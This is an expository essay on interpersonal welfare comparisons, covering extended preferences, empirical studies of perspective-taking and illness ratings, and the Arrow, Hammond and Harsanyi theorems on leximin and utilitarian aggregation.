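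Greaves and Lederman offer this only as a model for a rule that would also use the observers' utilities, which they don't yet have. They concede that independence is a natural condition and that they know of no clear argument against it. Letting a third option affect the result may be acceptable in an election, but it is harder to believe that whether Ana is better off than Ben depends on what observers think of somebody else's life.

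### The trilemma

In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman set aside the problem of combining rankings and object instead to the preference theory of welfare, according to which Ana is better off in x than in y exactly when she would prefer x if she were rational and well informed and considered only her own interests. Extended preferences were supposed to add comparisons between people to this theory without changing what it implies about each person's own life. Greaves and Lederman argue that this fails in one of three ways, depending on what "rational and well informed" means.

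If an observer needs only consistent preferences and knowledge of the ordinary facts, the acceptance principle fails. Greaves and Lederman turn Broome's academic and financial adviser into Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker. Olga may care so little for a banker's tastes that, if she had to have them, she would rather have them frustrated in an academic career than satisfied in a bank. She can prefer this without being inconsistent or ignorant of the facts.

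It may seem that we could ignore what Olga thinks of Neil's options, let each person's preferences settle how his or her own life goes, and use the observers only to compare different people. But this can lead to a circle. Suppose that Ana and Ben each prefer their own position in state v to their own position in state w. Everybody, including both of them, would rather be Ana in w than Ben in v, and would rather be Ben in w than Ana in v. If we respect all these preferences, then

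(v, Ana) is better than (w, Ana), which is better than (v, Ben), which is better than (w, Ben), which is better than (v, Ana).

The acceptance principle would prevent this, because Ana couldn't then disagree with Ben about which of his own positions is better. We could stipulate it, which may be enough for Harsanyi's purposes. But someone who wants to derive welfare from rational preferences would then be discarding some of those preferences only because they cause trouble.

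The second way is to require that a well-informed person also know who is better off than whom, and never prefer a worse position to a better one. The acceptance principle then follows, because if Ana prefers x, she is better off in x, and Carla knows this and ranks Ana's positions accordingly. But if Carla and Dan still have opposite preferences between a position of Ana's and one of Ben's, neither position can be at least as good as the other, because one of the observers would then prefer the worse position. This leaves only the comparisons that nobody disputes, as under the rule of unanimity.

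How serious this problem is depends on how much well-informed people would still disagree. It might be right that we can't rank Olga's life against Neil's. Greaves and Lederman think we couldn't rank the lives of almost any two people, but this is a conjecture about preferences that nobody has observed. If well-informed people still agreed about extreme cases, the result would be close to Pivato's incomplete ranking, which may be enough for some policies.

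The third way is to require that rational preferences match the facts about welfare exactly. All rational observers then agree, so uniformity is true by definition. But at least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational, and would have to give up something he or she deeply values to become rational. Because rational observers must agree, what Robert would prefer if he were rational also depends on what Sarah would prefer if she were, even if he has no interest in her. The account is also circular, because it defines rational preferences as those that match welfare, and welfare as whatever rational preferences favour. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those whose mathematical beliefs are true.

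They admit that this last version is consistent. But the requirement of agreement would be met whether everyone came to share Olga's ranking or Neil's. We could choose the ranking that requires the smallest change in people's actual preferences, but then we would again need a rule for combining those preferences.

### A basis other than extended preferences

Greaves and Lederman think a defender of the preference theory should try another approach. One is to compare where options rank in people's ordinary preferences, but Hausman has objected to such comparisons. Another is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, as we seem to do when we say that one child wants an extra scoop more than another does. This would support comparisons of both levels and units, but hardly anyone has worked it out.

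Broome is more radical and gives up ordinalism, because it rules out comparisons that we can plainly make. He looks for another basis for them. Many economists instead kept ordinalism and concluded that the comparisons are impossible. But they must then deny that Queen Victoria was better off than a Roman slave, which is much harder to believe than that welfare depends on something besides preferences.

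## How well people can imagine another's position

Even if Carla's judgements are coherent and other observers would agree with them, they can be wrong if she misjudges what Ana's and Ben's lives are like. She has to judge how Ana and Ben each rank x and y, which of them is worse off, and whether Ben's gain exceeds Ana's loss. She could be good at one and poor at another. For example, a woman may know that her husband prefers hiking to opera without knowing whether he is happier than she is.

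### Projecting one's own state

Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003), in *Social projection of transient drive states*, asked people at a gym whether hikers lost without food or water would be bothered more by hunger or by thirst. People who had just exercised chose thirst more often than people who were about to exercise. The likely explanation is that we first imagine how we would feel in someone's situation and then adjust for how that person differs from us, so our own thirst affects the first step.

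Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, tried to replicate and extend this work in two studies. People projected their thirst onto others more when it was strong and they had not been able to drink. Projection also depended on how similar they felt to the other person.

People who are comfortable tend to make the opposite error, underestimating how much thirst or pain affects other people, or themselves at another time. George Loewenstein called this the empathy gap.

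In the gym study, people misjudged which of two hardships would be worse for the same hiker. This kind of error can make Carla wrong about Ana's own ranking, and also about whether Ana or Ben would gain more. Suppose a painkiller would raise Ana's welfare by 5, while another treatment would raise Ben's by 4. If Carla is free of pain and guesses that the painkiller is worth only 3 to Ana, she will help Ben, even though Ana would gain more. Suppes required his observer to judge other people by the observer's own tastes, but real observers may do something similar without noticing.

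### Imagining compared with asking

Carla might try to avoid such errors by making more effort to see things from Ana's side. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) used 25 experiments to test whether this helps. When they described the experiments to 336 people, 68% predicted that participants told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would be more accurate than those given no such instruction.

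In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They had to identify emotions from faces or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or detect lies. In the next nine, most of them predicted another person's tastes or opinions, and that person was sometimes a spouse or partner. Participants who tried to imagine the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate overall. Across all 25 experiments the effect was d = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13. (The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and 0.2 is usually considered small.)

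The instruction did make people somewhat less self-centred, most clearly in a task about what a character with outdated information would believe. But being less self-centred does not always make people more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that they agreed about everything. Because their tastes were similar, adjusting away from their own opinions often made their predictions worse. Assuming agreement would not help Carla with people whose tastes differ greatly from hers.

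The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors could use any method. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements, either all of them or half. They discussed the statements without using the scale, so they still had to work out which number their partner would choose.

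| Predictor's method | Exactly right, out of 20 | Correlation with partner's answers | Number the predictor thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

The correlations are the most relevant figures for Carla's first task, because they measure how well people knew which statements their partner agreed with more than others. Partners knew a fair amount without asking, and asking improved their knowledge considerably, but only of the statements they had discussed. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, so an answer to one revealed little about the rest. When tastes are related, people should learn more from a few questions.

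Asking had helped, but people who had asked about every statement were not significantly more confident than the others. People in every group thought they had done much better than they had. Carla's confidence in her picture of Ana's life is therefore poor evidence that the picture is accurate.

These experiments tested whether telling people to imagine another's position more deliberately makes them more accurate. Eyal and colleagues found no sign that it does, and suggest that people gain accuracy only when they get new information. The results do not show that imagining is useless, because participants in the comparison groups also had to think about the other person to predict what that person thought or felt. Imagining may still remind someone to use what they already know, as when a politician stops to consider how a policy will affect the people living under it.

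Arrow and Harsanyi also assume that their observers know far more than these participants did. Carla might do better with a complete description of Ana's tastes and circumstances, but even partners of ten years don't have one.

### How people rate life with an illness

The evidence on illness bears more directly on comparing levels of welfare. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance asked people to rate the quality of life on dialysis on a scale from 0 to 1. Dialysis patients gave an average of 0.56, while healthy people estimated 0.39. Researchers later found similar gaps for other serious conditions.

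Suppose that Ana is on dialysis and that her accurate rating is 0.56, on a scale where 1 is full health. Ben has a different illness, and his accurate rating is 0.45. If Carla rates Ben correctly but puts Ana at 0.39, she will wrongly conclude that Ana is worse off than Ben. She will also overestimate the gain from curing Ana by almost 40%, putting it at 0.61 instead of 0.44.

The patients could instead be wrong. They may exaggerate how well they are doing to avoid seeming to complain, or remember their good moments better than their bad ones. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid these problems by asking people about their mood as they felt it. They matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people by age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments every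 90 minutes or two hours during the day, prompting them to record their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy group's 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.16). The healthy people also estimated what their mood would be after at least a year on dialysis, and failed to anticipate how well the patients had adapted. They also underestimated their own usual mood, whereas the patients estimated theirs quite accurately.

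The study was too small to rule out a modest difference in mood. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.23 or more, so it could easily have missed a real gap of 0.13. Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and those who were coping worst may have been less willing to do so. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that life on dialysis is mostly miserable.

The healthy people may make this mistake because they concentrate on what illness would change and forget everything that would stay the same. They may also underestimate how far people adapt. In that case, they imagine having Ana's illness while keeping their own habits and expectations, which falls short of the complete exchange that Harsanyi requires.

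But mood is only one possible measure of welfare. Ana may be as cheerful as her healthy neighbour and still badly want a kidney transplant. The acceptance principle requires Carla to rank Ana's life with the transplant above her life without it, because Ana prefers it, even if her mood would be the same. Riis and colleagues' results are therefore most relevant if, like Kolm, we compare people by their happiness. If we compare them by their preferences, the healthy people may have made a smaller mistake than the mood figures suggest.

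People make this kind of mistake about age as well as illness. *Hope I Die Before I Get Old* (Lacey, Smith and Ubel, 2006) compared two groups with average ages of 31 and 68. The older group reported being happier, but both groups believed that happiness declines with age. If the reports are accurate, both groups were wrong about which age is happier.

### Adaptation or a different use of the scale

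The conclusion that patients adapt depends on whether they use the rating scale as healthy people do. After years of illness, a patient may call a day "pleasant" that she would once have called "neutral". Her rating would then be higher than the one a healthy person gives when imagining her life, even if they agreed about what her days are like. Researchers call this scale recalibration. Asking patients about their mood at the time, as Riis and colleagues did, reduces errors of memory but doesn't prevent recalibration.

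Healthy people underestimate how well off patients are if patients have really adapted, but not if patients have only changed how they use the rating scale. The difference matters for policy, because in the second case patients' ratings would understate what a cure would be worth.

*Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* explains why it is hard to tell a mistaken forecast from a change in the standards people use to rate themselves. It discusses patients recovering from surgery who expected to improve after the onset of a disability but reported no improvement over time. They may have been too optimistic, or they may have raised their standards as they got better.

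Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are they really that happy?*, tested for recalibration among patients with lung disease or diabetes and concluded that it did not explain the results. Interview studies, however, suggest that recalibration does happen. *Response shifting* reviewed 14 such studies and found that researchers in ten of them had inferred recalibration from what patients said. Many patients compared themselves with people in poorer health or lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment.

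These findings are compatible, since some patients may change their standards while most of the gap between patients and healthy people reflects a real misjudgement. Lowering one's expectations could also be a way of adapting. If Ana no longer expects to travel and so minds less that she can't, her standard has changed, and her life may also feel better to her.

Ratings are even less reliable for comparing gains. Suppose Ana's rating falls from 5 to 4 and Ben's rises from 6 to 8. These ratings show that Ben gained more than Ana lost only if the steps are the same size for both people and all along the scale. Fabian (2024) describes a long dispute among psychologists over whether such scales measure distances or only rank answers. One review of papers in three leading psychology journals found that every paper using such ratings analysed them as if the steps were equal.

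People also use scales differently. One person's 70 out of 100 may correspond to another's 80, and one person may use the whole scale while another uses only 40 to 60. Economists who have repeated answers from the same people often look only at changes within each person. This removes constant differences, such as one person always answering ten points higher, but not differences in how widely people spread their answers. The same two problems arise with vNM utility, because its zero and unit are arbitrary for each person.

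### Experiences the observer has never had

Observers in the experiments made mistakes about lives that they could at least partly imagine. The American philosopher L. A. Paul, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that some experiences can't be imagined well enough to make a rational choice about them. Her main example is having a child. In outline, her argument is:

1. The value of an outcome for you depends partly on what it would be like to live through it.
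2. You can't know what it is like to have your first child until you have one.
3. You therefore can't tell in advance how good it would be for you.
4. A choice based on what you think it would be like is therefore not rational.

Paul applies this to people who choose to remain childless as well as to people who choose to become parents. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it and tell you that it is wonderful, but you still don't know what it would be like because you have never been one. According to a review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the experience may also change your preferences, and it is unclear whether you should decide by your current preferences or your later ones.

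Paul allows that it can be rational to choose such an experience to find out what it is like. That doesn't help Carla, because she will never live Ana's life. If Paul is right, Carla can't use her imagination to value a position that involves an experience she has never had, such as parenthood or a sense she lacks. This can matter a great deal in practice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out, many people can decide whether someone else should gain a sense through surgery.

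One reply is that knowing what something is like is a matter of degree. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, argues that some versions of Paul's argument may use two different standards. It is plausible that you can't know *exactly* what parenthood is like until you are a parent, but less plausible that you need to know this exactly to judge whether parenthood would be good for you. Someone who has cared for a younger brother knows something about it. *Expecting the Unexpected* similarly argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, often closely enough for us to assign probabilities to how desirable we would find the new ones.

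This reply seems right for most of the comparisons that policy requires. Carla may never have been in severe pain for years, but she has been in pain, and she can tell that years of it would be bad. The reply is weaker when two lives are close in value, because a small error could reverse their ranking. The dialysis studies also show that partial knowledge can mislead, since healthy people know what tiredness and long medical appointments are like but still misjudge the patients' moods.

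Testimony from people who have become vampires helps Carla more than it helps someone deciding whether to become one. That person may not trust friends whose tastes changed when they became vampires. But the acceptance principle requires Carla to judge a vampire's options by the vampire's own tastes, so the friends' reports are the evidence she needs. If they all say they would rather be rich vampires than poor ones, Carla should rank being a rich vampire above being a poor one, whatever she thinks of vampires. She can't learn from their enthusiasm for being vampires whether being a poor vampire is better than being a rich human, because humans and vampires may judge that differently.

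### What asking can correct

Asking works best for finding out how people rank their own options. If Carla asks Ana whether she prefers x to y, Carla no longer has to guess, and her own thirst or taste in music should matter much less. Ana may still lie, not know her own mind, or be wrong about an option she hasn't tried. Healthy people who say how bad dialysis would be for them have never been on it, so a policymaker should ask patients instead. Patients can also be wrong about their own futures. Halpern and Arnold (2008), in *Affective Forecasting*, pointed out that there was no direct research on how accurately patients predict their well-being after a medical decision, although other people are often poor at predicting theirs.

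Asking also helps us judge someone's level of welfare when we are wrong because we don't know what their life is like. A healthy person who hears that dialysis patients spend most of their week in a good mood has a reason to raise her estimate of their welfare. But if Ana and Ben each rate their lives at 6 out of 10, Carla still doesn't know whether they mean the same thing by 6. If she asked why they chose that number, she would probably discover large differences in meaning, but she might miss small ones.

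Researchers sometimes try to put everyone's answers on one scale by asking people to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary lives. If Ana rates a life 70 and Ben rates it 80, the difference may show how differently they use the scale, but only if they imagine the life in the same way and agree about how good it is. The method therefore assumes the skill that the experiments call into question and some of the agreement that Broome doubted.

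Asking about gains raises a similar difficulty, because Ana's answers, however many she gives, can't show how large a step on her scale is compared with a step on Ben's.

Carla could look for someone who has lived in both positions, such as a person who was healthy for years before starting dialysis. If that person's standards haven't changed, they judge both lives by the same ones. But the comparison depends on memory, and the healthy people in Riis and colleagues' study underestimated their own mood even when recalling the week that had just ended.

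## From comparisons of levels to priority for the worst off

Suppose Carla has ranked everybody's positions correctly but doesn't know how large the gaps between them are. She still has more information than Arrow's original rules could use, since they relied only on each person's own ranking of the states. In his 1978 paper, Arrow considered which rules this extra information makes possible. Adding a few further conditions rules out all of them except leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off. Arrow assumed a single agreed ranking of positions and so set aside the problem of observers who disagree.

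### Which changes to the numbers matter

Let u(x, i) be a number for how well off person i is in state x. A rule uses all these numbers to rank the states for society. The numbers usually contain more detail than we have evidence for, so we have to say which details the rule must ignore. Economists do this with an invariance condition, which describes changes to the numbers that must not affect the ranking.

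Arrow's original theorem assumes ordinal invariance. Each person has their own strictly increasing function gᵢ, and we may replace u(x, i) with gᵢ(u(x, i)) for every person and state. These changes preserve only each person's ranking of the states, so we cannot use the utilities to determine whether Ana is better off than Ben.

Under co-ordinal invariance, everybody must have the same strictly increasing function g, so we may replace u(x, i) only with g(u(x, i)). This preserves the order of all the positions, including comparisons between people, but not the size of the gaps. The square root is one such function. Applied to Ana's and Ben's numbers, it gives:

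| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worst-off position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State x, original numbers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| State y, original numbers | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| State x, square roots | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| State y, square roots | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The sum is higher for y with the original numbers and for x with their square roots. Leximin ranks x above y both times, and would do so whatever increasing function we applied to the numbers, because it depends only on the order of the positions. Both sets of numbers fit Carla's ranking, so she can't tell which is right and has no basis for adding them up.

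Utilitarianism satisfies a different invariance condition. Its ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive number, and we can also add a different constant to each person's numbers. These changes preserve comparisons of gains but not of levels. Leximin violates this condition, since adding 10 to both of Ana's original numbers reverses its verdict.

### Arrow's conditions

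Arrow used five conditions besides co-ordinal invariance. The rule must also work for any set of numbers, and there must be at least three states.

- **Binary relevance:** society's ranking of two states depends only on how well off people are in those two states.
- **Anonymity:** if Ana and Ben exchange all their numbers, society's ranking stays the same.
- **Strong Pareto:** if nobody is worse off in x than in y and somebody is better off, society ranks x above y.
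- **Elimination of indifferent individuals:** if some people are equally well off in every state, it makes no difference how well off they are.
- **Minimal equity:** in at least one case, one person is better off than everybody else in both of two states, disagrees with all of them about which state is better, and does not get his or her way.

Binary relevance adapts Arrow's independence condition, and anonymity is much stronger than his ban on dictators. The elimination condition, which is less familiar, excludes rules whose ranking of two states can depend on the level of someone who is equally well off in both. One such rule judges each state by its middle position. Suppose Ben's level is 3 in x and 2 in y, a third person, Finn, has 5 in x and 9 in y, and Ana has the same level in both. If Ana's level is 0, the middle position is 3 in x and 2 in y, so the rule favours x. If her level is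 100, the middle position is 5 in x and 9 in y, so the rule favours y.

### The argument for two people

Arrow sketches a proof for two people, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) give the full version in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. They first show that binary relevance and strong Pareto make the labels of the states irrelevant. Anonymity makes people's names irrelevant too, so only the levels of welfare can matter.

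Ana and Ben disagree about two states, x and y, and Ana is worse off than Ben in both. Ana has 3 in x and 0 in y, while Ben has 5 in x and 9 in y. From worst to best, the positions are (y, Ana), (x, Ana), (x, Ben) and (y, Ben), with the numbers 0, 3, 5 and 9. A second disagreement has the same order but the numbers 1, 2, 50 and 51. Some increasing function turns the first four numbers into the second four, so by co-ordinal invariance society must decide both cases in the same way. This holds even though, if we read the numbers literally, Ben's gain from y is larger than Ana's loss in the first case and equal to it in the second.

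In such disagreements, society must therefore always side with the worse-off person, always side with the better-off person, or always declare a tie. Strong Pareto rules out ties. Suppose x and y tie, and let w be the same as x except that Ana has 2 instead of 3. The positions in w and y have the same order as those in x and y, so w and y must tie too. Then x and w tie, which contradicts strong Pareto, because x is better for Ana and no worse for Ben.

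If society sides with the worse-off person, leximin follows. Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* gives a short proof that uses a third state. In the original example, Ana and Ben both have 4 in x, so neither is worse off there and the rule doesn't directly rank x against y. Let z be a state in which Ana has 1 and Ben has 2. Both are better off in x than in z, so x beats z. Ana is worse off than Ben in both z and y, and she prefers z, so z beats y. Therefore x beats y.

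The same method works whenever the lowest position in x is better than the lowest in y. We may first have to exchange Ana's and Ben's positions in one of the states, which anonymity allows. If the lowest positions are equally good, strong Pareto ranks the states by their higher positions.

If society instead sides with the better-off person, let z be a state in which Ana has 6 and Ben has 7. Then z beats x because it is better for both of them, and y beats z because Ben, who is better off, prefers it. So y beats x. This rule is leximax, which mirrors leximin by comparing the best-off positions first and then the second best-off. Under leximax, the best-off person gets his or her way in every case that minimal equity describes. Minimal equity therefore excludes leximax, and only leximin remains.

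### From two people to many

Hammond equity, named after the British economist Peter Hammond, requires society to side with the worse-off person. It applies when one person is worse off than another in both x and y, the worse-off person prefers x, the better-off person prefers y, and everybody else is indifferent. Society must then rank x at least as high as y.

The condition mentions a conflict between only two people, but its consequences extend much further. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that a rule which always settles two-person conflicts by leximin must use leximin for the whole society, given independence and no restrictions on people's welfare. Sen's article makes the step easy to follow. Add Finn to Ana and Ben, and consider three new states:

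| | Ana | Ben | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State p | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| State q | 2 | 60 | 8 |
| State r | 1 | 60 | 90 |

Finn is indifferent between p and q, so only Ana, who prefers p, and Ben, who prefers q, disagree. Ana is worse off than Ben in both, so society ranks p above q. Ben is indifferent between q and r, so only Ana and Finn disagree, and society ranks q above r for the same reason. Society must therefore rank p above r, even though Ben and Finn both prefer r and would gain enormously from it if their numbers measure the size of gains. Adding more people in the same way can make one person's preference override everyone else's.

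Sen called this the least acceptable part of leximin. If we know nothing about the size of gains and losses, it seems reasonable to side with the worse off of two people, but he doubted that it makes sense to side with one person against a billion. He also found the name "elimination of indifferent individuals" spine-chilling and the condition's implications disturbing.

### Two ways to reach leximin

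Hammond and Steven Strasnick, then a philosophy student at Harvard, worked independently on deriving leximin from a condition about two people. Bosmans and Ooghe summarise Hammond's 1976 theorem as showing that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. Hammond told Mongin (*Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, 2019) that Sen had already set out the essential idea of the equity condition in a 1973 book. He added that the idea perhaps went back to Pigou and Dalton, who argued in 1920 that transfers from rich to poor increase social welfare.

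D'Aspremont and Gevers showed how Arrow's framework leads to the equity condition. They proved that co-ordinal invariance and the elimination condition, together with the other conditions, force society to side always with the worse off or always with the better off. They also added a minimal equity condition.

These results support leximin in different ways. Hammond's theorem needs no invariance condition, so it applies even if we can measure gains and losses exactly. Someone who thinks that a huge gain for Ben should outweigh a tiny loss for Ana will reject Hammond equity. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's argument, we side with the worse off because we have no information about gains, and the same critic can answer that we do have some.

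Sen illustrates the difference with an imaginary speaker who only ranks positions on weekdays but at weekends can also judge the size of the gaps between them. On Saturdays she puts the best position in y at 10 and the worst at 0, and the two positions in x at 5 and 2. The sum is 10 for y and 7 for x, but she still recommends x, so she gives priority to the worse off even when she knows the size of the gains.

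D'Aspremont and Gevers also showed that leximin and utilitarianism share all the conditions except the one about invariance. If we replace co-ordinal invariance with the condition that allows comparisons of gains, adding up welfare is the only rule left. They doubted that needing less information was a good reason to choose leximin. Once we allow comparisons between people at all, they thought, the difference in how hard the information is to get is illusory.

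They left open which rules remain if we can compare both levels and gains. Mongin reports that Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that essentially only leximin and utilitarianism then satisfy the axioms. Hammond thought that deciding between them required deeper principles, and he later came to favour a form of utilitarianism.

### Arrow's reservations

Arrow was not fully convinced by the argument he had presented. One of his doubts, which he credited partly to the philosopher Robert Nozick, was that it treats the best off and the worst off symmetrically until minimal equity comes in. With co-ordinal information, we know only that people in the middle are somewhere between the two ends. This makes the ends of the ranking special but gives no reason to favour the bottom over the top.

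Minimal equity requires only one case in which the best-off person loses. If we instead required one case in which the best-off person wins against everyone else, which sounds just as modest, the other conditions would lead to leximax. So the theorem can't be used to persuade someone who favours the best off. It shows that anyone who rejects leximax but accepts the other conditions can't have only a moderate concern for the worst off.

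Arrow raised the same question about Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Why should they consider the worst position they might occupy rather than the best? Rawls appeals to risk aversion. Another natural answer is that a given benefit is worth more to someone who has little. But that answer compares gains, so it uses information that co-ordinal invariance excludes, and it brings us close to utilitarianism.

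Another doubt concerns continuity. Suppose Ana and Ben both have 4 in x, while in y Ana still has 4 and Ben has 9. Leximin favours y. If Ana had 3.99 in y instead, leximin would favour x, however much Ben gained. Arrow thought that a small enough loss to the worst off should not outweigh a large enough gain to everyone else.

A defender of leximin could reply that "small" means nothing when the numbers only rank positions. Arrow answered that we can describe the loss in goods instead, such as a spoonful of sugar a year. We can then require that tiny changes in goods don't abruptly reverse society's strict preferences, but no rule satisfies both this requirement and all the other conditions. Maximin, which is based only on the worst-off position, avoids the sudden reversal, but it ranks the two states equally when Ana has 4 in both, and so violates strict Pareto.

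Arrow saw continuity as a small step towards utilitarianism, because it lets large benefits to others justify some harm to the worst off. He thought ordinary policies rarely involve this choice, since there are usually better ways to help the better off than hurting the worst off.

Saving for the future is an exception. We usually expect later generations to be better off than we are. Suppose the present generation has 4 and the next will have 6, and an investment would change this to 3.9 and 8. Leximin forbids the investment, and would even favour using up some of what we have inherited, as long as our successors remained better off than us. Arrow thought that most people approve of some investment if it gives the next generation more goods than the present one gives up. Rawls had a separate account of just saving, but Arrow found it unclear because it seemed to avoid a rigid maximin rule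 without offering a definite replacement.

I think this case is the hardest for leximin, since every society has to decide how much to save. None of Arrow's conditions limits leximin to people who live at the same time, though a defender could propose that limit. Arrow concluded that even ordinal comparisons between people may provide too little information to account for our intuitions about justice.

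### How Rawls's own principle differs

Arrow remarked that his result was ironically related to Rawls's work. It leads to something like Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. But Arrow's version concerns welfare, while Rawls's concerns primary goods, which people need whatever plan of life they choose, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.

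Rawls imagines two people with the same income. One is content with milk, bread and beans, and the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If Carla imagines being each of them, with that person's tastes, she will probably conclude that the wine lover is worse off, and leximin then gives the wine lover priority. For Rawls, neither has a stronger claim, because their incomes are equal. He holds that people can adjust their tastes to the income they expect, and that it would be unfair to give less to those who have done so to spare those who have not.

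Rawls also wanted a standard that citizens with different ideas of a good life could apply in public. He thought they would never agree in practice on how to compare happiness. Primary goods avoid much of the difficulty of imagining other people's lives, but they leave out differences that an observer would notice. If two people have equal incomes and one is chronically ill, they are equally well off on an index of income. Rawls set special medical needs aside and assumed that everybody's capacities fell within a normal range. He hoped first to work out how much society should spend on the ordinary medical needs of people within that range, and then perhaps to extend the solution to harder cases. He admitted that if he could not solve even the ordinary case, he might have to abandon the idea of primary goods.

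An index of primary goods could replace welfare in Arrow's theorem, and the mathematics would still work. But strong Pareto would then favour a state in which people have more primary goods, even if all of them preferred another state.

Rawls was puzzled by the theorems. In a 1977 letter reproduced in Wolff's *A Letter from John Rawls* (2016), he mentions "4 or 5 proofs" of the difference principle and says that it is hard to know "what their real significance is". Wolff had argued that Strasnick's proof failed because it used Arrow's ordinal framework, whereas Rawls implicitly assumed cardinal utility. A reader of Wolff's post replied with a passage from *A Theory of Justice* in which Rawls says that ordinal judgements are enough to find the worst-off position and improve it. The two-person argument above also uses only the order of the positions, so Wolff's objection does not affect it.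 Rawls's puzzlement is still understandable, because he defends priority for the worst off by considering what free and equal citizens could accept, and Arrow's conditions include nothing about citizens or agreements.

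## Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem

Arrow's observer ranks only positions, so his conditions lead to a rule that ignores the size of gains and losses. Harsanyi's observer also ranks lotteries over positions, and the rankings of lotteries show how much more one position is worth to the observer than another. By the impartial observer theorem, these rankings and three more premises yield a rule that ranks social states by people's average utility.

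Harsanyi first published the idea in 1953, in a paper he had written as a student in Sydney. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, he wanted to refute the claim that vNM utility had no significance for social welfare. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, say he went against the practice of welfare economists of the time, Arrow included, who assumed that people knew for certain what each option would bring. The 1953 paper was two pages long and had no symbols, and Harsanyi did not set out the argument formally until his 1977 book.

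### Vickrey's version

Vickrey's *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk* (1945) proposed to measure the utility of extra income by observing the risks people take. Vickrey hoped this would help with questions about how to distribute income. A single paragraph of the paper describes a chooser who keeps his own tastes and doesn't know which income will be his. Harsanyi said he had reached this idea independently.

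Suppose the chooser can join a society in which two people each earn $25,000, or one in which one person earns $4,000 and the other $49,000. If his utility is the square root of his income in thousands, the equal society is worth 5 to him and the unequal one (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5, so he joins the equal one. A chooser who doesn't mind risk, and whose utility is his income in thousands, compares 25 with 26.5 and joins the unequal one.

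Vickrey's argument therefore gives a single ranking for society only if everyone has the same attitude to risk. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik objected to this assumption in 1968. People's attitudes to risk differ, and Mongin sees no reason why they shouldn't.

Mongin thinks the assumption also hid a deeper fault. It matters a great deal whose tastes the chooser uses when people want different things, as with the pork and the beef. If total income is fixed and each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the choice of tastes hardly seems to matter, because equal incomes give the highest average utility whatever the exact utility function is.

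In a 1955 footnote, Harsanyi removed this fault by having the observer take on each person's tastes. His 1953 paper contained nothing like this, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

### The four premises

In Mongin's reconstruction, every observer has three sets of preferences. Carla has personal preferences between social states, extended preferences between lotteries over positions, and moral preferences between social states, which she forms when she judges impartially. Suppose society has n members, and let L(x) be the lottery that gives a chance of 1/n of each of the positions (x, 1), …, (x, n). The theorem has four premises:

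- **vNM:** each observer's extended preferences between lotteries over positions satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- **Equal chance:** an observer morally prefers x to y exactly when her extended preferences rank L(x) above L(y).
- **Acceptance:** an observer ranks (x, j) above (y, j) exactly when person j prefers x to y.
- **Uniformity:** all observers have the same extended preferences, between lotteries as well as between positions.

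The conclusion is that we can represent each person's own preferences by a utility function uⱼ such that everybody's moral preferences rank social states by

w(x) = (1/n) Σ uⱼ(x),

where the sum runs over all n members of society.

### The proof

1. By the vNM premise, we can assign a number v(x, j) to every position so that Carla always prefers the lottery with the higher expected v.
2. The lottery L(x) gives each position in x a probability of 1/n, so its expected value is (1/n)v(x, 1) + … + (1/n)v(x, n). Call this w(x).
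3. By equal chance, Carla morally prefers x to y exactly when w(x) is greater than w(y).
4. For each person j, define uⱼ(x) as v(x, j). By acceptance, uⱼ(x) is greater than uⱼ(y) exactly when j prefers x to y, so uⱼ represents j's own preferences.
5. Putting uⱼ(x) in place of v(x, j) in step 2 gives w(x) = (1/n) Σ uⱼ(x).
6. By uniformity, the same v represents every other observer's extended preferences, so they all arrive at the same w.

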